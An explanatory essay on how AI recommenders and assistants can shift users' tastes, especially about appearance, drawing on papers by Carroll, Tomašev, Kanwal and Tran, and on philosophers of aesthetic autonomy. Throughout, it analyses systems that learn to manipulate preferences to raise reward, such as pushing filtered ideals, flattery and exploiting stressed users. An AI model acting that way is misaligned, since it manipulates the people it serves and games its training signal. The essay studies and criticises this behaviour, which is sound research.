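An influence incentive exists when the behaviour that scores best in training also changes the user's preferences, whether or not anyone intends this. Suppose developers train an appearance app to collect as many likes as possible over a year. The app has thousands of edits for people who want smooth skin and full lips, but little to offer someone who is happy with her face. Training tries many ways of choosing edits and keeps those that collect more likes. If a few weeks of filtered portraits lead some users to prefer smooth skin, versions of the app that start with such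 portraits will have more likes by the end of the year, and training will favour them.

In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. More content may exist for them, and people who strongly like one kind of thing may click more than people with mild tastes. A recommender trained only to get the next click isn't rewarded for making users easier to satisfy later, though it can still shift their tastes by accident. YouTube, Meta and others have worked on training recommenders for long-term engagement, which strengthens the incentive to steer users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. There is still little evidence that real recommenders have changed people's tastes.

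### A reward that can change

Researchers usually describe this kind of training as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system faces a situation *s* and takes an action *a*, the situation changes to *s*′, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) scores the step. The goal of training is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest total score. The horizon is the number of steps the total covers.

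In this model the reward function never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dynamic-reward model, in which it can. The model adds θ, the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences and any beliefs or moods that affect her judgement. Each state of mind has its own reward function, *R*(θ; *s*, *a*, *s*′). After each action, a transition rule gives the probability of every possible next situation and state of mind, so an action can change the person as well as the world.

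A person can therefore score the same action differently in different states of mind. She can also have views about how a system should treat her when she feels differently, as when someone on a diet tells an assistant to refuse her later requests for fast food. If no policy scores best in every state of mind, the model has no correct answer until somebody decides which scores count.

The paper's main example is a man whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, but its numbers also apply to appearance advice. Nora sends selfies to an assistant. At each step, it can either leave her taste alone or push a filtered ideal, for instance by showing her an edited version of her face and praising it. A push gives her a taste for the filtered look. If the assistant then leaves her alone, her original taste returns.

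| Nora's taste when she judges | Score for leaving her alone | Score for a push |
|---|---|---|
| Her own taste | 10 | −100 |
| The filtered taste | −100 | 100 |

One obvious goal is to maximize the sum of how happy Nora is with each step at the time. The first push scores −100, because she still judges it by her own taste. Every later push scores 100, because she now judges by the filtered taste. Over two steps, pushing totals 0 and leaving her alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. In general, pushing scores 110 less than leaving her alone on the first step and 90 more on each later step, so over a horizon of *n* steps it has the higher total when 90(*n* − 1) > 110, which is true for three or more steps.

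If Nora objected more strongly, pushing would only take longer to become the better option. Even if the first push took 1,000 points off the score, pushing would still score higher over 13 steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two states of mind and a permanent change. If the person's average score after the change is higher than the best average possible without it, making the change always scores higher over a long enough horizon.

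### Eight ways to keep score

The 2024 paper compares eight objectives. In the table, *R*(θ; *a*) leaves out the situation, which never changes in Nora's case, and Σ is the sum over all *n* steps. Her taste is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step *t* and θₙ at the end. The last two columns show what the assistant does if the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | What counts | Nora starts with her own taste | Nora starts with the filtered taste |
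|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ *R*(θₜ; *a*ₜ), her taste at each moment | Push | Push |
| Final | Σ *R*(θₙ; *a*ₜ), her taste at the end | Push | Push |
| Initial | Σ *R*(θ₀; *a*ₜ), her taste at the start | Leave alone | Push |
| Natural-shift | The same sum, using the taste she would have had at each step without the assistant | Leave alone | Push once, then leave alone |
| Constrained | The real-time sum, but her taste must develop as it would have without the assistant | Leave alone | Leave alone |
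| Myopic | *R*(θₜ; *a*ₜ) for the current step only | Leave alone | Push |
| Privileged | Σ *R*(θ*; *a*ₜ), where the designer picks θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every taste she could come to have must score the policy at least as high as inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Someone could defend the real-time objective by saying that, if the numbers are right, Nora is happier with the filtered taste. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes 100 points mean the same to her before and after the change. They also give a case where pushing is hard to defend even on that assumption. Suppose that, by her own taste, Nora gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for a push, while by the changed taste she gives 25 and 20. Either way, she would rather be left alone. The assistant pushes anyway because she gives both options higher scores after the change.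 Over ten steps, pushing nine times and then stopping earns 185 points, whereas leaving her alone earns 50.

A sensible reason to use the final objective is that people often judge things better in hindsight. But it gives no weight to Nora's objection to the first push, so the assistant pushes even when it plans only one step ahead (100 points against 10). Chat assistants are usually trained in a similar way, because people rate an answer after reading it, and flattery in the answer can lead them to approve of it.

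With the initial objective, the assistant gets no credit for satisfying tastes Nora develops later, so it seems to have no reason to change her taste. That protects her if she starts with her own taste. But if she already had the filtered taste when the developers recorded her preferences, the assistant keeps pushing that taste and steers her back to it whenever she drifts toward her own, which is called lock-in. Asking her again every month may not help, because each time she would report the taste the assistant had kept in place.

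The initial objective can also lead the assistant to change someone's taste. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition urges him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is unhappy at every step. It would also urge someone who longs for a dramatic makeover to get one and keep it, even though they would hate living with it.

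The natural-shift objective allows for growing up, because it counts the tastes a person would have developed anyway. An assistant following it would still push the poet into poetry, since he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. It also could not help people develop better than they would have alone. The constrained objective avoids influence altogether, but this makes inaction the only acceptable policy in most of the paper's examples. Nearly any picture might nudge Nora's taste, so an appearance adviser that strictly obeyed the constraint could hardly show her anything.

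Short-sighted training doesn't reward an assistant for shaping Nora's taste in advance, so at first the assistant doesn't try to change it. But if another app has already given her the filtered taste, the assistant will keep pushing it. It may also influence her in ways that backfire later, as clickbait does when it gets a click today but loses the reader's trust. YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

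A system that makes one choice at a time can also act as if it were planning ahead. Suppose an app always picks the edit with the highest predicted chance that the user will still subscribe in six months. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, if the developers keep retraining the predictive model on new data, the app ends up behaving like a system that plans over the whole six months.

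The privileged objective works well if the designer picks the right taste, but this leaves the original problem of deciding which taste is right. One candidate is the taste Nora would have if she were calm, fully informed and free of bias. Nobody can put her in that state and ask her, or reliably infer that taste from what she says now.

The last objective permits influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. It then rules out any permitted policy if another scores higher by at least one taste and no lower by any. This can work when a person's possible selves agree about something. In the paper's example, Taylor can't choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, but all of Taylor's possible selves think that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. Nora's two tastes agree on nothing. A single push lowers the total by 110 according to her own taste,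 so only inaction qualifies, even if she already has the filtered taste and asks for more. Under this rule, a policy can also be blocked by tastes that she would have only if the assistant had pushed them on her.

### The same numbers with a different story

Most readers will probably want the assistant to leave Nora alone. In another example from the 2024 paper, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy, she is glad of them and wants the trainer to keep nudging her even when she is tired. The scores and transitions are identical to those in the conspiracy example, but many people would approve of the nudge.

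Appearance advice has such cases too. A girl who hates her freckles may resent an assistant that keeps showing her admired portraits of freckled people, then come to like freckles and be glad it did. If her case has the same numbers as Nora's, any objective that uses only those numbers must recommend the same thing in both. A designer who wants different answers has to make the objective consider something else, such as whether the assistant deceived the user.

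More data wouldn't remove this difficulty, because the designer in the model already knows every state of mind and how each action changes it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either keep the system nearly inactive or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable, but are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of acceptable influence.

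### Penalising induced shifts in a simulation

In 2022, before the comparison of objectives, Carroll and colleagues tried a practical compromise. They trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. The users tended to adopt tastes that suited what they expected to see. Their choices were also more predictable in some parts of the circle, where a recommender could please them more reliably. The researchers chose this setup to expose the recommender's incentive to influence users, so the results don't show how common that incentive is on real platforms.

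The researchers trained the unpenalised recommenders only to satisfy users' current preferences. For the penalised ones, they added two scores with equal weight, one for how well the chosen items suited the user's initial preferences and one for how well they suited the preferences the user would have developed with a random recommender. They trained a short-sighted and a long-horizon version of each. The table gives average totals when the researchers used the true model of the users.

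| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted, unpenalised | Long-horizon, unpenalised | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the recommender induced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Those under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 on the usual measure, the highest result, by shifting users to tastes it could satisfy. Judged by their initial preferences, what users ended up choosing was worth about nothing (−0.08). The penalty raised the score based on initial preferences to 6.21 and lowered the usual score to 5.28. The paper calls this loss slight, but it is about 30%, and a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

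The penalised recommender was bound to do better on scores that its training rewarded, so the experiment shows that the penalty works as intended but doesn't show that users are better off. The recommender also served users' initial tastes better than their tastes at the time (6.21 against 5.28). That seems to protect users if the recommender caused the change, but if a user had grown tired of something, the recommendations would be out of date.

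### How the researchers estimated the baseline

The ideal no-AI baseline would be the taste of someone who knew every option and could choose freely, but nobody can observe such a person. The researchers instead used a random recommender, because it at least has no strategy, and estimated its effects in four steps.

1. They collected 10,000 histories, each ten steps long, of what earlier recommenders had shown simulated users and what the users had chosen.
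2. They trained a model to predict a user's next preferences from such a history. Since preferences are invisible in real data, they assumed a rule linking preferences to choices and adjusted the model until its predictions explained the choices.
3. They used the model to simulate users of a random recommender. It predicted a user's preferences, drew a random selection, simulated a choice, added that to the history and started again.
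4. They averaged the results over 1,000 simulated histories.

The estimate closely resembled what happened when the simulated users actually received random selections. The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the recommender entirely on the learned model. The penalised version scored 5.48 by induced preferences and 5.61 by initial ones when tested on the simulated users themselves. Without the penalty, the scores were 6.40 and −1.24.

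But the learned model understated the harm. For the unpenalised recommender in the table, it estimated a score of 1.28 by initial preferences, when the true score was −0.08, and 2.05 by the random baseline, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher. A company could use such a model to choose between two recommenders, but not to establish that either one is harmless.

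### What is Nora's taste without AI?

A random recommender still draws from the pictures that exist, so if most of the faces people post are filtered, most of the faces it shows will be too.

Suppose Nora would prefer a lip fullness of 2 in a world without AI images, and that people's preferences move halfway towards what they see. The average face online has a lip fullness of 4, so a random feed moves her preference to 3. A recommender that shows her faces at 5 moves it to 3.5. Compared with the random feed, the recommender has shifted her taste by 0.5, but AI systems together have shifted it by 1.5. Using the random feed as the baseline therefore leaves out most of AI's influence, because AI images have already affected what the feed contains.

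Assessing one company's influence at a time can hide the combined influence of several. Three popular filter apps might have much the same effects, and their users might switch to another if one disappeared. Each company could then truthfully say that people's tastes would be the same without its app, even if tastes would be very different without all three.

Nora's taste on the day she joined the app is easier to measure than the taste she would have had without AI, but earlier apps may already have shaped it. If she joined at 13, few people would want an adviser to hold her to that taste at 30. Nobody can observe what she would have liked without AI, and other influences would have shaped that taste anyway. People who grew up with few digital images could give some idea of it, but they differ from Nora in many other ways.

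It isn't clear what "doing nothing" means for a chat assistant. If Nora asks which of two selfies is better and the assistant declines to answer, she may take the refusal as polite criticism or try a harsher app. The clickbait example in the 2024 paper has a similar problem. It counts showing ordinary news as inaction, which the paper describes as somewhat arbitrary.

### Replies to the baseline problem

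In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe their baselines as "safe shifts", changes that they have some reason to trust. They combine two baselines because each has obvious faults. A recommender whose effects are very different from these baselines deserves a closer look, but may turn out to be fine. The penalty's defenders therefore don't need to claim that a random feed reveals anyone's true taste.

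An app that knows which photographs carry a filter could add a third baseline, a random feed of unedited faces. In Nora's case, this might give her a preference close to 2. Comparing this with the ordinary random feed would show how much of her shift came from filtered pictures, and the rest would be due to the recommender's choices. The new baseline would miss older influences, but the developers could see the 1.5 points from filtered pictures as well as the 0.5 from the recommender.

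The 2024 paper adds that when inaction is especially hard to define, developers should be more careful about influence. This is reasonable advice for a company deciding whether to launch a product, but it doesn't help much with a product that millions of people already use, because withdrawing it would also change what they see.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that designers should govern their systems' influence on preferences instead of seeking neutrality. In their view, every design has such influence because people form preferences through interaction with tools, other people and even the questions that researchers ask them. They criticise the unambiguously desirable objective for this reason. Inaction always passes its test, and in real settings would often be the only option to pass.

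Their alternative keeps the goal of improving people's lives but limits how a system may change them. They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. One limit caps how much conflict among these layers can build up over time. If Nora enjoys compliments on her edited face but wants to be someone who doesn't fuss about her looks, an assistant that serves the first wish at the expense of the second would reach that cap. A second limit requires reflective endorsement, so at the end she must not wish that things had gone differently.

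Both limits could fail to protect Nora. The assistant could reduce her inner conflict by making selfies her whole identity, because all the layers would then agree. The second limit, like the final objective, uses her judgement at the end, so a fully converted Nora would approve. Much of the protection would have to come from two other conditions, that preference changes be free of manipulation and grounded in accurate beliefs. Applying these conditions requires a test of legitimate influence. Kanwal and Tran's framework is a mathematical sketch that they have not yet tried on people or in a simulation.

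### Assistants that hold on to old preferences

If changing people's tastes is risky, an assistant that faithfully remembers what each user has liked might seem safer. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind modeled how such assistants might affect a whole population while social norms change. Their model is about values in general, but it can be read as a model of taste, with norms such as how much makeup people expect to see at work.

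Let *V* be what the user currently values, *M* the assistant's record of it and *E* the current norm. Leaving out friends and chance, the model has two rules:

change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

The user moves towards the assistant's record with strength α and towards the norm with strength *w*, while the assistant updates its record at speed λ. If the norm moves steadily at speed *v*, the user ends up trailing it by

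(*v*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ).

Without the assistant's pull, the lag is *v*/*w*. With the default settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. The distance between the user and the assistant's record settles at *v*/λ, which doesn't depend on α. A stronger pull therefore leaves the user further behind the norm without making the assistant seem a worse match for her values. In the model, people use an assistant more when it matches their values, so they keep relying on it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

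They also ran simulations, typically with 1,000 pairs of users and assistants. After a sudden, extreme change in norms, users with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) stayed far from the new norm and kept using their assistants. The paper describes the second group as trapped, but the simulation ended 120 steps after the change. Under the model's equations and default settings, these users would continue to approach the new norm, but very slowly. Their remaining gap eventually halves about every 89 steps, compared with every 32 for users with the weak pull and every 14 for those with no pull.

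The lag grows if the assistant also selects what users see. If half of what they learn about current norms comes from the assistant's record of their own values, the default lag rises from 40 to 90 times the norm's speed. For example, someone whose assistant chooses all the fashion pictures she sees to match last year's taste can't easily notice that fashion has changed.

Norms also depend on people, so anchoring everyone can slow changes in norms. In an extension of the model, institutions adjust to what the population values. If they adjust as strongly as individuals adjust to norms, change runs at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. Adding assistants with the default pull cuts it to a third of that speed. An assistant that seems to leave each person's taste alone could therefore still make a whole society's taste change more slowly.

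Assistants also reflect values that their developers chose, which another extension of the model represents as a fixed point that pulls on every assistant's record. Suppose two groups have local norms at +1 and −1, and the developer's standard is at 0. With the default settings and a developer's pull of 0.1, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. This halves the difference between them, although they have no contact with each other and neither group's norm has changed.

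These results depend on assumptions that fit some values better than they fit tastes. The model defines users' benefit as closeness to the current norm, and the assistant never knows more about that norm than the user does, so its influence can only do harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish good changes in norms from bad ones, and that attachment to older preferences may sometimes protect people. If the norm is moving towards filtered faces, an assistant that slows Nora's adoption of it might help her.

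Their remedy is an adaptive assistant that influences the user less when she is far from the current norm and restores its influence once she has caught up. It can also update its record faster during that time. In simulations, this freed users from obsolete values after a sudden change. The researchers warn that very fast updating may make the system swing back and forth. With tastes, a system that updates this fast could also treat a passing mood as a lasting change.

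The remedy has a worse problem when applied to appearance. The assistant would give less weight to a user's recorded taste whenever that taste was far from the norm, whether she had fallen behind the norm or had never wanted to follow it. A woman who has always liked heavy eyebrows and crooked teeth would get the least support for her own taste and be fully exposed to the influence of everyone else's. To avoid this, the assistant would have to know why she differs from the norm, which it can't tell from the distance between *V* and *E*.

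## When is influence on someone's taste legitimate?

The scores can't distinguish Nora, whom an assistant pushes towards a filtered face, from the girl whom an assistant teaches to like her freckles. The difference might be whether the person approves of the change on reflection, whether she could see the influence and resist it, whether she still judges for herself, or whether the new taste is really hers.

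### Approval on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, or what people want, from second-order desires, or what they want to want. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire and would rather be a painter. People can also want to look at something without endorsing that desire. IAI's *The world as will and streams* describes aesthetic weakness of will as "basically the business model of Netflix".

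On the reflective endorsement view, an assistant may change Nora's taste if she approves of the new taste after considering how she came to have it. The influence on the girl with freckles would presumably be legitimate if she stayed grateful after learning that the assistant had chosen the portraits deliberately.

However, a single influence can produce both a taste and the approval of it. A fully converted Nora, for instance, might have been persuaded that anyone with self-respect looks after her skin. Frankfurt didn't think the origin of a desire mattered, so his own version of the idea doesn't guard against this kind of influence.

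But people don't always come to approve of what they do. Brown describes an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set screen-time limits that were hard to override. Although they weren't paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept them until the final weeks, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. Evidently, these people had used their phones heavily without approving of it. The experiment measured time rather than taste, though, and people notice a lost evening more easily than a change in which noses they find attractive.

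Another solution is to require approval from the earlier Nora as well as the later one. This would protect her, but it would also block changes that people are glad of afterwards. Knight told PsyPost that many listeners took a long time to appreciate hip-hop. A rock fan who was warned that a radio station would make him love hip-hop might well have switched it off. It would be fairer to ask the earlier Nora a more general question, such as which of her tastes she is happy to have challenged. She might accept challenges to her taste in music but not to her opinion of how her own face should look.

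Researchers could also test how much people's approval of their current taste depends on not knowing how it was influenced. They could tell a random half of an app's users exactly how it chose the portraits they had seen, then ask all the users whether they were happy with their current taste. If approval was much lower among those who had been told, the others' approval would be weak evidence that the app's influence was legitimate.

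### Seeing the influence and resisting it

Some methods of influence seem wrong even if the person influenced is delighted with the result. Brown cites an account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities. They discuss a leaked strategy document in which Facebook described using posts and pictures to work out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". An app that waited for such a moment to offer a slimming filter would be manipulating its user, whatever she thought of the picture.

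The process that shapes someone's taste can go wrong even if nobody manipulates them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster wrote about people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The fox doesn't notice his wants adapting to what is available. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want something else, and with learning about an option by trying it. An adapted preference tends to reverse when the options change, so the fox would probably want the grapes again if he could reach them.

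An app whose forty filters all smooth the skin could produce sour grapes. A user who likes visible pores can't have them in a flattering photo and may come to think they are ugly. The balanced feed at the end of the proposed experiment on room styles would be a version of Elster's test. If users lost their taste for pale rooms once dark ones were equally available, they had probably adapted to the earlier feed rather than learned something about wood.

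If influence on taste were legitimate only when people noticed it, nearly all the tastes anyone has would count as illegitimately formed. A child, for example, doesn't notice herself picking up her mother's idea of a nice kitchen.

A more sensible requirement is that people can find out about an influence and escape it if they want to. The daughter can ask her mother what's wrong with dark cupboards, argue with the answer and eventually buy her own. Users of a recommender are worse off because even the engineers rarely know which categories the system has constructed, as Brown points out. An explanation wouldn't be enough by itself either, since knowing that a face has been altered doesn't seem to prevent adaptation. A user who wants to resist needs a way to stop seeing such faces, preferably without leaving the app where her friends are.

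### Judging for oneself

Even honest, welcome and correct advice can deprive a person of something valuable. Nguyen argues in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020) that people try to judge beautiful things correctly, but mostly for the sake of the looking, comparing and reconsidering this requires rather than to have correct judgements. Similarly, board game players try to win, though they may be playing for the sake of the game. Someone who simply adopts an expert's verdict may end up with a correct judgement, but misses the activity that was the main reason for seeking one.

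Nguyen imagines Brandon, who goes round museums with an audio tour. Brandon looks at every painting the tour mentions, finds each detail it describes and accepts its verdict only once he can see what it means. His opinions are therefore reliable and first-hand. But he never picks out a detail himself, and he has no opinion about anything that doesn't have a tour. Nguyen contrasts him with Kate, who thinks hard about every film she sees but also confidently dismisses films she hasn't seen. Brandon's individual opinions are more trustworthy than Kate's guesses, but Nguyen thinks Kate has a much better aesthetic life.

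Someone who photographs every outfit for a chatbot before leaving the house is in Brandon's position, even if the chatbot gives good advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendation and Aesthetic Flourishing* (2026), Cross similarly argues that relying too heavily on Spotify and Netflix can reduce people's autonomy, exploration and eventually satisfaction. He mainly blames the aim of captivating users, which favours content that is attractive and effortless at first but reshapes people's tastes in ways that tie them to the platform. His argument is about what can happen, and the evidence is mixed on whether recommenders widen or narrow what people listen to.

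Nguyen thinks it makes sense to let experts suggest a film, since they are good at finding things worth attention, and then to form one's own opinion of it. When a musical friend praises an album that a listener found dull, the listener has a reason to play it again, but not to adopt the friend's view. Nguyen also contrasts two responses to an argument about the film *Paprika*. One person ends the discussion by announcing that 83% of critics liked it, while another reads some good critics and watches the film again with their points in mind. A chatbot that gives a room 6 out of 10 is doing something like the first. If it remarks that the bookcase hides the best window, the user can look at the room again with that in mind.

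Nguyen's experience with food shows why satisfaction is a poor guide to whether influence on taste is legitimate. He used to be happy with fast food and TV dinners. After a trip with a friend who knew more about food, he went home to a small town and found that he no longer enjoyed most of what he could buy there. A recommender that counted likes would have rated the trip as harmful, but he thinks it improved his aesthetic life because he had learned something.

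*My Delicate Taste* argues for deferring to better judges, using an example from Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows*. Miss Beevor, a violin teacher with no talent, believes that her pupil Cordelia is a genius. The famous teacher Hans Fechter hears Cordelia play and is scathing. Miss Beevor could reasonably conclude that she was wrong simply because Fechter is the better judge, even if she still can't hear the fault. The paper defends trusting people who are better qualified, but not people chosen at random. It also points out that someone can know there are great poems in Chinese without having read any, so not every aesthetic belief requires first-hand experience. Those who think first-hand experience is necessary can reply that they mean only beliefs about particular works.

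Nguyen could accept the verdict on Miss Beevor. She is listening to advise a girl about a career, not for pleasure, so she needs the right answer. Nguyen limits his account to appreciation and says that art historians, who want correct facts about the spread of a style, sometimes ought to defer. How much a person loses by deferring therefore depends on what she wanted when she asked. A complete beginner may also need to defer for a while. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) reports that even philosophers who compare deference to giving a child a calculator in a maths lesson make an exception for novices.

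Whether an AI system is a better judge in the first place is a separate question. According to the encyclopedia, Wallbank argues that people have few ways to check whose aesthetic testimony is reliable. If a critic's verdicts match mine, this shows that we have similar taste but not that either of us has good taste. Researchers can compare a chat model's ranking of faces with strangers' ratings, but nobody has a comparable test of whether a nose would be more beautiful if it were smaller.

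### Being oneself

People often defend a taste by saying it's part of who they are. The encyclopedia describes arguments by Levinson and Riggle that someone who gives up cherished judgements because a critic disagrees gives up part of their personality. If they're right, an influence could be legitimate in every other way and still involve a loss, because it replaces a person's own style with a better but generic one.

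According to Brown, people are more authentic when they act on desires they endorse and when they understand themselves. Current recommenders tend to damage the first because they learn mainly from behaviour. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula that adds 1 × the probability of a like, 3 × the probability of a comment, 10 × the probability of a share and 4 × the expected viewing time, with deductions for things such as clickbait. The formula has no term for what the user would like to want. Someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may be enjoying it, hating it or not watching it at all, and a woman who stares in horror at a video of botched lip fillers may be shown more like it.

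Recommenders can also help people understand themselves. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist labelled "sapphic". Someone might similarly discover from her feed that she has always liked bare concrete. But people can misread these recommendations. In another of Brown's examples, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women and concludes that she must behave like one, when the posts may only reflect which part of London she lives in. Brown therefore wants recommenders to include an explanation of what "users like you" means.

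One difficulty is that people have no finished self for their tastes to match. A 14-year-old hasn't yet decided what she likes, and an adult may form a preference only when somebody asks about it. Brown accepts this but thinks that people who create themselves still need to know facts about themselves, such as which surroundings suit their temperament. That reply works better for choosing a career than for choosing an eyebrow shape, since it's hard to say which facts about a woman would make thick eyebrows right for her. But some features matter to people for reasons a stranger can't see. For example, a woman may value the nose an app would narrow because she inherited it from her grandmother.

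Brown's two parts can also conflict. If House had chosen every playlist herself, she would never have asked for the one that taught her something. Brown suggests that a recommender could tell users which group has habits like theirs and ask whether they want more of what that group likes. This would give users control and some chance of surprise, but many ignore the controls platforms already provide.

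### Constructive Alignment's five conditions

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas in Constructive Alignment, which sets five conditions on how a system may change its user. They model her beliefs separately from her preferences, since people often want things because of false information. They also separate the AI's actions from the design around them, such as the order of a menu. A filter that is on when the app opens may influence people more than the same filter three menus down, and designers choose between the two.

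In the table, *D* is the conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values at step *t*, and γ reduces the weight of later conflict. Δ is the distance between the preferences she is expected to have with the system and those she would have under some baseline. The last column contains judgements about current methods, not results from the paper.

| Condition | Requirement | Can researchers measure it today? |
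|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ γᵗ*D*(*t*) stays below a cap | Partly, with surveys |
| Reflective endorsement | Her regret at the end, judged by her preferences then, stays below a cap | Partly, by asking her |
| Bounded influence | Σ Δ(*t*) stays within a budget *B*, and each Δ(*t*) stays below δ | Yes, with a comparison group |
| Epistemic integrity | Errors in the beliefs behind her preferences aren't expected to grow | Yes, where the answers can be checked |
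| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of her preferences, the more it keeps her options open | Only very roughly |

To measure inner coherence, researchers could ask a user to rank three versions of a selfie twice, first by how much she feels like posting each one and then by how well each fits the person she wants to be. They would then count how many of the three pairs she ordered differently. Reflective endorsement is easy to ask about but hard to measure well, because the user has to compare what happened with alternatives she never experienced.

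Researchers can check epistemic integrity whenever a belief implies a testable prediction. Suppose a user is 60% sure that most strangers will prefer the retouched version of her photo, and after a month with an app she is 90% sure. If most strangers actually prefer the plain version, her squared error has risen from 0.36 to 0.81. The same result across many users and photos would show that the app violates epistemic integrity. A chat model that overrates faces could also violate it if users believe the scores.

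Empowerment usually means how much a person's actions affect which futures she can reach. Researchers can calculate this in small simulated worlds, but not for a person choosing clothes. A crude substitute would be to measure how much an app's results change when users ask for something different.

Bounded influence is the most practical of the five, since an experiment with randomly assigned groups can estimate Δ. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ measures the total distance from the baseline at each step, so δ limits how far a person can end up from the baseline, and she could reach that limit in one step. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. A user whose preferred lip fullness rises by 0.5 for ten weeks uses 5 units, while one whose preference rises by 2 for a single week uses only 2. The budget therefore penalises a small lasting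 change more than a large brief one. That may be right for lips, but the same rule would count against a music teacher whose pupils go on loving Bach.

How much influence is legitimate depends largely on the baseline used for comparison, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. For education, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. By analogy, a makeup assistant could be allowed as much influence as a human makeup artist, which seems more reasonable than allowing it none. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention doesn't work when existing preferences reflect harm such as discrimination. If a girl wants lighter skin because classmates have insulted her, a strict limit on influence would prevent an assistant from helping her like the skin she has.

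The paper doesn't set any of the caps, and it presents the conditions as one possible set. In the paper's view, the demands on a system should also grow with its influence. A shop's sofa finder that people use once would then need far less scrutiny than an assistant that comments on someone's face every morning.

### Why individual consent may not be enough

All these tests apply to one person at a time. In *Perfect Me* (2018), the philosopher Heather Widdows argues that beauty standards aren't justified just because people choose to follow them, since each person's choice, even if made freely, affects what others have to do. As more people conform, the minimum for looking acceptable rises. Body hair removal, one of her examples, has become so routine for many women that those who don't do it stand out.

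Suppose five colleagues have portraits on their company's website. Ana retouches hers because she likes the effect. Beth will retouch hers if one colleague has, Carol if two have, Dee if three have and Eve if all four have. Soon all five portraits are retouched, even if everyone but Ana would have preferred a website with no retouching. If an app asked each of them whether she was happy with her edit, all five would say yes.

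All fashion puts some pressure on people to conform, and nobody needs permission from colleagues to wear a good suit. The pressure matters more when conforming is expensive, painful or hard to undo. Retouching a portrait takes a few seconds, but fillers wear off, so a person who feels obliged to have them has to keep paying for them.

Checking each person's consent also fails to detect a loss of variety. Suppose an app moves the five people whose preferred lip fullness is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 halfway to 3. Their preferences shift by 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and all five are content. If the app had moved them the same distances in the opposite directions, to 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, each would have used the same amount of the influence budget, but the average gap between two people would have risen from 2 to 3 instead of falling to 1. Neither a single user's record nor the average preference, which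 stays at 3 in both cases, shows which of these happened.

People who aren't users may also lose out. A woman whose lips are at 1 used to match the favourite of one of the five. After the narrowing, nobody's favourite is below 2, and nobody asked for her consent. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that effects like these can't be reduced to a series of individual problems, but leave them for later work.

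But more variety isn't always better. Cross (2024), in *Social Aesthetic Goods and Aesthetic Alienation*, argues that many of the richest goods in people's aesthetic lives consist in doing things together. If personalised feeds gave everybody a different favourite band, tastes would be extremely varied, but people would have no fellow fans to go to concerts with. Users could accept every recommendation and still lose this shared enjoyment, which none of them could replace alone.

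An assistant also shouldn't push Nora towards an unpopular look just to make people's choices more varied overall. When several options suit a user about equally well, it can preserve some variety by choosing between them at random. The user loses almost nothing, and people with similar requests don't all get the same answer. Companies could also publish how often their assistants make each common recommendation, which wouldn't require measuring anybody's taste.

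### "What should I change about my face?"

This request implies that something needs changing, and an assistant that lists faults accepts that assumption. It would be better to ask first what prompted the request. If the user wants a good photo for a job application, she needs advice about light and camera angle. If she wants to know how strangers will react to two pictures, a prediction is useful, provided the assistant makes clear that it is predicting their reactions and not measuring her worth.

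If a user wants to look different, the assistant can first suggest changes she can undo, such as a haircut, different glasses or differently shaped eyebrows. She can then live with the change for a few weeks and decide whether she approves, which is much harder after surgery. The assistant should give its reasons and admit that other people would choose differently. It also shouldn't mention her nose if she hasn't, partly because she may never have disliked it, and partly because a model that criticises noses will do so in very many conversations.

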